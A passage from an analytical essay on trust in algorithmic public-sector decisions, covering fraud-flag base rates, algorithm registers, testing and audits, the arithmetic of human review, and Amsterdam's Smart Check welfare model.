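$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

The same system, with the same 95% and 5%, gives very different results at other rates of fraud:

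| Fraudulent claims in 10,000 | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 2% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

The caseworker's guess would be right only if half of all claimants were cheating.

The office could also have truthfully written that the system is 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly. That figure would be even less informative, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about all 9,900 honest claims and therefore 99% accurate.

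A reader needs three figures to work out the 16%: the share of frauds the system catches, the share of honest claims it flags, and the share of all claims that are fraudulent. The office left out the third. Most readers would not do the calculation anyway, so the office should publish the answer: "Of every 100 claims we flag, about 16 are fraudulent and 84 are honest." A claimant can understand that without training, and so can a caseworker about to stop somebody's payments.

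An average can also hide differences between groups. If 900 of the honest claims come from people with irregular work, the system might flag 30% of these, or 270, and 2.5% of the other 9,000, or 225. The total would still be 495, and the office could still truthfully say that it wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. But an honest claimant with irregular work would be twelve times as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants, so she would need the figure for her own group.

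She should also ask how the office knows that the system catches 95% of fraud. If its staff investigate only flagged claims, they never find the frauds that the system missed, and the true figure could be much lower. To estimate that figure, the office would also have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims, and it should state in the entry whether it did.

Institutions may object that publishing details of a fraud detector helps people to cheat. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows UK organisations to withhold information for this reason, and also to protect law enforcement or commercial interests. This is a fair reason to withhold which inputs trigger a flag, but not the error figures, because knowing that 84% of flagged claims are honest doesn't help anyone get a false claim past the system.

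### What statements do to trust

Publishing such figures helps people only if they respond to how good or bad the figures are. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's prediction with a statement of its accuracy performed best, ahead of those who saw the prediction with an explanation. This held even when the stated accuracy was only 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Spillner and colleagues conclude that any statement about accuracy increases trust.

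The better performance doesn't show that the participants made good use of the figure, because the AI alone was more accurate than they were. A higher figure may still raise trust more than a lower one. But if even 50% is reassuring, an office can publish a poor system's accuracy with little risk of losing readers' trust, unless it also gives a comparison, such as how often caseworkers are right without the system.

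Surveys of trust can mislead too. In Spillner and colleagues' Eurovision experiment, the group with made-up explanations followed the AI less often but reported trusting it more. A government that surveys readers of its register could easily get a similar result and mistake it for success.

Notices seem to have the opposite effect from accuracy figures. In experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI. An institution that expects the same reaction has a motive to omit the notice, and it would then keep more trust than an honest institution.

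If a claimant trusts a decision only because she doesn't know an algorithm was involved, her trust doesn't rest on evidence that the decision is reliable. She loses nothing worth having when a notice tells her, so that loss of trust isn't a reason to withhold notices. But a bare notice gives her no evidence against the system either, and it may make her equally suspicious of a good fraud detector and a bad one. A notice that linked to the register entry, with the error figures in it, would at least let her find out which kind she is dealing with.

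One stated aim of the UK standard is to "drive public understanding and trust". Onora O'Neill would object to the aim of driving trust, since she thinks institutions should try to deserve trust, not increase it. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the UK government evaluated how well the records increase understanding and trust, but it doesn't give the result.

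### Who can use the information

O'Neill's more basic complaint about transparency is that institutions can publish any amount of information without giving people the means to assess it. For example, a reader can go through the 46 risk factors in the DARAT entry, but she can't judge from them whether the tool predicts violence well. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the related point in 2018 that people can see inside an algorithmic system without understanding it. Pi and colleagues cite their work among studies suggesting that transparency can produce unwarranted reassurance. Critics of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers call the result "ethics theater".

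The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who builds on O'Neill, worries that transparency can lead experts to make up reasons for outsiders, or to avoid doing anything they can't justify to the public in simple terms, even when it would be better. This can happen because their real reasons often make sense only to other experts. An experienced fraud investigator might drop a useful clue because it would look odd in a register.

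For public bodies this pressure can also be healthy. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, describes how filling in an entry might discipline civil servants by making them consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. If officials can't say publicly why they use someone's postcode to select them for investigation, perhaps they should stop using it. Nguyen's worry seems stronger for a doctor's judgment, which patients want to be as good as possible, than for a state's choice of whom to suspect.

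Another answer to O'Neill's complaint is that most people don't need to assess the information themselves. The Open Government Partnership, an international body, reports that members of the UK public were unlikely to look up algorithmic records but were glad they existed and wanted specialists to scrutinise them on the public's behalf. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data similarly argues that civil society organisations can read the records and tell the public what they find.

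Amnesty International UK used register data in its 2025 investigation of police algorithms, and Pi and colleagues learned from that investigation that DARAT was on hold. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register, which had recorded 55 tools used in administrative decisions by 2025, according to *Public law litigation in the automated state*. A simple description of a method can sometimes be enough for the people affected, as it was for Australians with false welfare debts once campaigners had publicised how the government averaged their incomes.

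In the Netherlands, Nieuwenhuizen found that watchdog groups and oversight authorities, which are supposed to act on the public's behalf, did not find the registers useful. She concludes that the registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

The contents of the entries may explain much of this. The Dutch standard has no separate field for training data, and neither it nor the more ambitious standard that a network of European cities developed has a field for attaching a model card. Peljto and colleagues suggest adding one, so that the public could read a short entry and specialists could open the technical documents behind it. The fraud figures would be useful in both. A claimant could read that 84 of every 100 flagged claims are honest, and a journalist could check whether that had changed since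 last year. If an official stopped a payment because of a flag, the claimant's lawyer could cite the office's own figures on how often flags are wrong and ask a court whether the official had made reasonable inquiries first.

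## What else can justify trust when explanations fall short?

If a benefits office publishes how often its flags are wrong, claimants learn something useful even if nobody can explain any of the flags. Medicine has long worked in a similar way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of using it. Alex London, whom Taylor cites on doctors' reasoning, concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where people know little about causes.

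### A tested record

London adds that good explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because their theory of cancer predicted that this would stop it returning. Clinical trials later refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates. London would therefore treat an AI system much like a drug. Regulators would approve it only for particular tasks, after trials comparing it with current practice, and someone would keep checking it afterwards.

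Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a version for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. It argues that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper borrows an example from Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but you can infer little about tomorrow's cup if an unreliable machine made today's by luck. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning.

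To find out whether a simulation is reliable, Durán and Formanek suggest four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Verification means checking that a program carries out the intended calculation, and validation means comparing its results with real-world data. A bank would verify its credit model by checking that the software computes scores correctly, and validate it by comparing the scores with actual defaults. Robustness analysis means looking for results that differently built models share, since these are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak basis for trust on its own, because an expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

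Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. A loan applicant who believed an accurate model because she liked the bank's logo might count as justified, although she would only be deferring to it. To rule out such cases, Durán and Formanek add a second requirement that anyone who calls a process reliable must be able to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. They admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

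### What a record leaves out

A model's track record describes past cases, and conditions change. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that detected patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model could have an excellent record in one hospital and fail in another that orders tests in a different sequence.

An average is also weak evidence about one person, and it isn't always clear which average applies. Suppose a self-employed woman of 55 applies for credit, and the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants over 50 but only 70% of self-employed applicants. The bank could look only at self-employed people over 50, but narrower groups contain fewer past cases, and it may have just six on file. If the model was right about five of them, that is weak evidence that it is reliable for people like her, because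 tossing a coin would do at least as well 11% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't settle whether an institution had any right to decide in this way. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) focuses mainly on AI systems that help to govern people, that is, to settle, implement and enforce an institution's rules. He argues that those who govern must follow proper procedures and have proper authority, and that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do.

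Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of its choices. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't establish her authority, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any. A system that chose better constables would not solve this.

On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. She may have no valid complaint if the decision was right, but everyone else can still object to how the institution made it. The public needs to know which rules and data the institution used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have altered the result, and who is responsible. It doesn't need the technical details or a letter about every case. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar adds that cost-benefit analysis is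 not enough to justify governing power.

Lazar goes too far when he writes that people who don't know how a decision is made must assume a substantial chance that it is unreliable, because a good test record would lower that chance. But testing alone would not have shown that the Australian government had no right to apply its income-averaging rule to welfare claimants, because somebody first had to find out what the rule was.

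### Checks, and who checks them

An institution can start by testing a system on its own past cases before using it. A claimant could understand the result: "We tried the system on 1,000 of last year's claims, and it was wrong about 70." The number of cases matters. If a system is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without a mistake is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A system with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 cases all right, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out that error rate. Ruling out an error rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 cases.

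Because the institution is assessing its own system, a regulator should choose the test cases and withhold the correct answers until the system has responded. Even those answers can be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cautions that the labels used as correct answers in its experiment were human judgments.

An independent audit goes further, because outsiders choose what to test. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of decisions by a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few systems in public use have been independently evaluated. Privacy law is one obstacle. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wanted to audit a welfare model in Amsterdam, the city could not legally hand over claimants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports published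 the data and code, so anyone can repeat its calculations, but it concedes that the city could have supplied false numbers. It saw no sign of this, though the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A data protection authority with legal access to the records could check both the city and the journalists.

Certification summarizes test results in a form a claimant can take in at a glance. It provides evidence only if bad systems fail, just as an explanation provides evidence only if it is less convincing when the output is wrong. People should therefore look at how many applications the certifier has rejected and how many certificates it has withdrawn. A certificate should also name the version, task and population it covers, and expire when any of them changes. If developers pay the certifier, it has a reason to be lenient, so a public body would need to retest some of the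 systems that passed.

Appeal statistics have the advantage that they come from real decisions, but they are easy to misread. Suppose two benefits offices publish the following figures, and each also has independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Overturned on appeal | 100 (50%) | 400 (20%) |
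| Wrong refusals nobody appealed, estimated from the sample | 490 (5%) | 80 (1%) |
| All wrong refusals | 590 | 480 |

Office A looks much worse when judged by the share of appeals that succeed, and four times better when judged by the number. Most of its mistakes go uncorrected, which neither figure shows. An office could also improve its numbers by making it harder to appeal. The sample prevents this, as long as the reviewers don't see the system's output, since seeing it might lead them to repeat its mistakes. An ombudsman could draw the sample.

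Liability gives institutions a reason to find their own errors. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 500 people a year and must pay £1,000 for each proven mistake. If everybody claims, it pays £500,000, and spending £200,000 on testing that halves the errors cuts payouts by £250,000. If only one person in ten claims, the same testing cuts payouts by £25,000 and isn't worth the money. Liability therefore depends on people discovering mistakes, which they have trouble doing. It can still give non-experts useful evidence through insurance. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated how often the office errs, so a sharp rise in the premium would be a warning if the office had to publish it. Courts would decide what counts as a mistake, and higher courts would check their decisions.

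### Human review

Governments usually make the simpler promise that a person will check the output. Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials have discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Those 7 generally call for officials to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

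Green concludes that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. Automation makes people, including experts, scrutinise cases less. They follow inaccurate recommendations, reject accurate ones, and usually make matters worse when they override an algorithm. Restrictions on solely automated decisions may encourage institutions to add an official who rubber-stamps everything. Green thinks promising human oversight makes people feel safer about adopting algorithms than they should, and lets vendors and policymakers escape blame for the harm algorithms cause.

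The arithmetic helps to explain why overriding so often backfires. Say a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *a*. An official overrides a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *r* of its right ones. She reduces the number of errors only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,r \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer reduces its errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Suppose she overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 4% of right ones, a ratio of 10 to 1. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the 50 errors and introduces 38 new ones, so the total rises to 68. A decent reviewer will therefore probably make a good system less accurate, though she can improve a poor one.

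Newer research is a little more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that officials often override recommendations, so they aren't all accepting them automatically. But overriding a recommendation doesn't prove that an official considered it carefully. In one sentencing study, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. A model that included extra details from the case reports, such as homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation, predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse, so the better judges were probably using relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have.

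*Fault Lines* (2026), based on interviews in the UK public sector, describes a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment, read the summary and saw that it described something completely different. Without that check, an interviewee said, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan. Here too, catching the error depended on having information to compare the output with, which an official looking at a fraud score usually lacks.

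Working conditions matter as well. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to benefits caseworkers. Avola's entry in an algorithm register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, for example, and have to justify every disagreement in a report that other staff then check. Most tired people would accept a recommendation with one click rather than write a report to reject it.

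*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers clearly that they may override the system, training them on cases known to be wrong, and making sure overriding doesn't hurt their careers. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a system passes on only the cases it scores as uncertain, reviewers won't see its confident mistakes.

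An institution could test its reviewers by mixing old cases with known answers into their normal work and publishing how many errors they caught and how many they introduced. This would also produce evidence from real offices, which is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

### Verification in place of explanation

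The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI*, by Afroogh and colleagues, proposes that institutions stop offering post-hoc explanations to end users and verify systems instead. Experts in each field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Non-experts would rely on certified systems much as patients who trust a doctor or pharmacist take paracetamol, even though scientists still don't completely understand how it works. Research into how models work would continue, but nobody would present its results to claimants as reasons.

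One logical argument against explanations seems to prove too much. According to this argument, the simpler model behind a post-hoc explanation never matches the black box completely, so people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. The same reasoning would apply to a city map, which leaves out nearly everything, yet people find their way with it without a second map to explain the first. They only need to know roughly how far to trust it, which someone can test.

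The empirical argument is stronger. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. Afroogh and colleagues also argue against the compromise of having experts check the explanations, because an expert's endorsement can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful, and the public would only get misinformation with an expert's approval.

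The proposal has two weak points. It sometimes has experts certify a system and sometimes has them verify individual outputs. Verifying outputs is human review and has the same problems. The comparison with medicine also works only if the expert is on the non-expert's side. A patient can choose her doctor, but a refused loan applicant has no credit-modelling expert of her own, and the bank's experts serve the bank's interests.

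*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand what a system does, make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments with chest X-rays give little support to the claim about accuracy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) address the charge that preferring interpretable systems to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

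The best reply is probably that inspection can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but using the network to decide who could go home might have killed people. London answers that the network had correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that developers should validate a system for the decision it will inform. He is right, but a trial of using the network to send patients home would have put asthmatics at risk. A doctor who could read the model might have found the problem without such a trial.

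That is an argument for letting experts look inside models before deployment, but it doesn't show that a patient would learn anything from an explanation of her own score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People could read Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check. The fullest accounts of it are Lighthouse Reports' methodology and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

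When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of faulty applications. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

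Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets, say, had added to her score. The model used 15 inputs and flagged anyone scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for them. It gave the journalists several versions of the model, and they made up an applicant to see how the model would score her.

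The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

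The city then tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applicants, without consequences for them. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they tended instead to wrongly flag more women and more Dutch nationals.

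Nobody could have read the model's bias off its formula, since nationality and gender weren't in it. Whether it was biased also depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
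| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. No adjustment could have made all four measures equal. Judging from the figures, 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the others were sound. If the model had flagged 30% of the sound applications in each group, it would have wrongly flagged 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of the rest. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

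To do this, it changed the weights in the training data. Faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less and sound ones for more, and the reverse was true for Western nationalities. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and full-time parents had become even more likely to be wrongly flagged compared with other people.

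The city ran a live pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The sources disagree about the pilot's design. The Pulitzer Center story says caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

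The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even though anyone could read the formula. Some of it may have been chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

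Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

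The readable model had been useful because people could see which inputs it used and argue about them before anyone's payments were at stake. But an explanation of one applicant's score would have been equally clear and faithful before and after the reweighting, so the applicant couldn't have told from it which version was fairer. To find out, the city had to investigate people and count its mistakes by group. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test was a partial exception because it found bias without consequences for the applicants, but it did not predict what happened in the pilot.

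Better results would not have satisfied every critic. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. Lazar raises the same kind of question, and measuring error rates cannot settle it. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model's purpose, data and human checks in some detail. In the entry, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot, and has not added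 the results.
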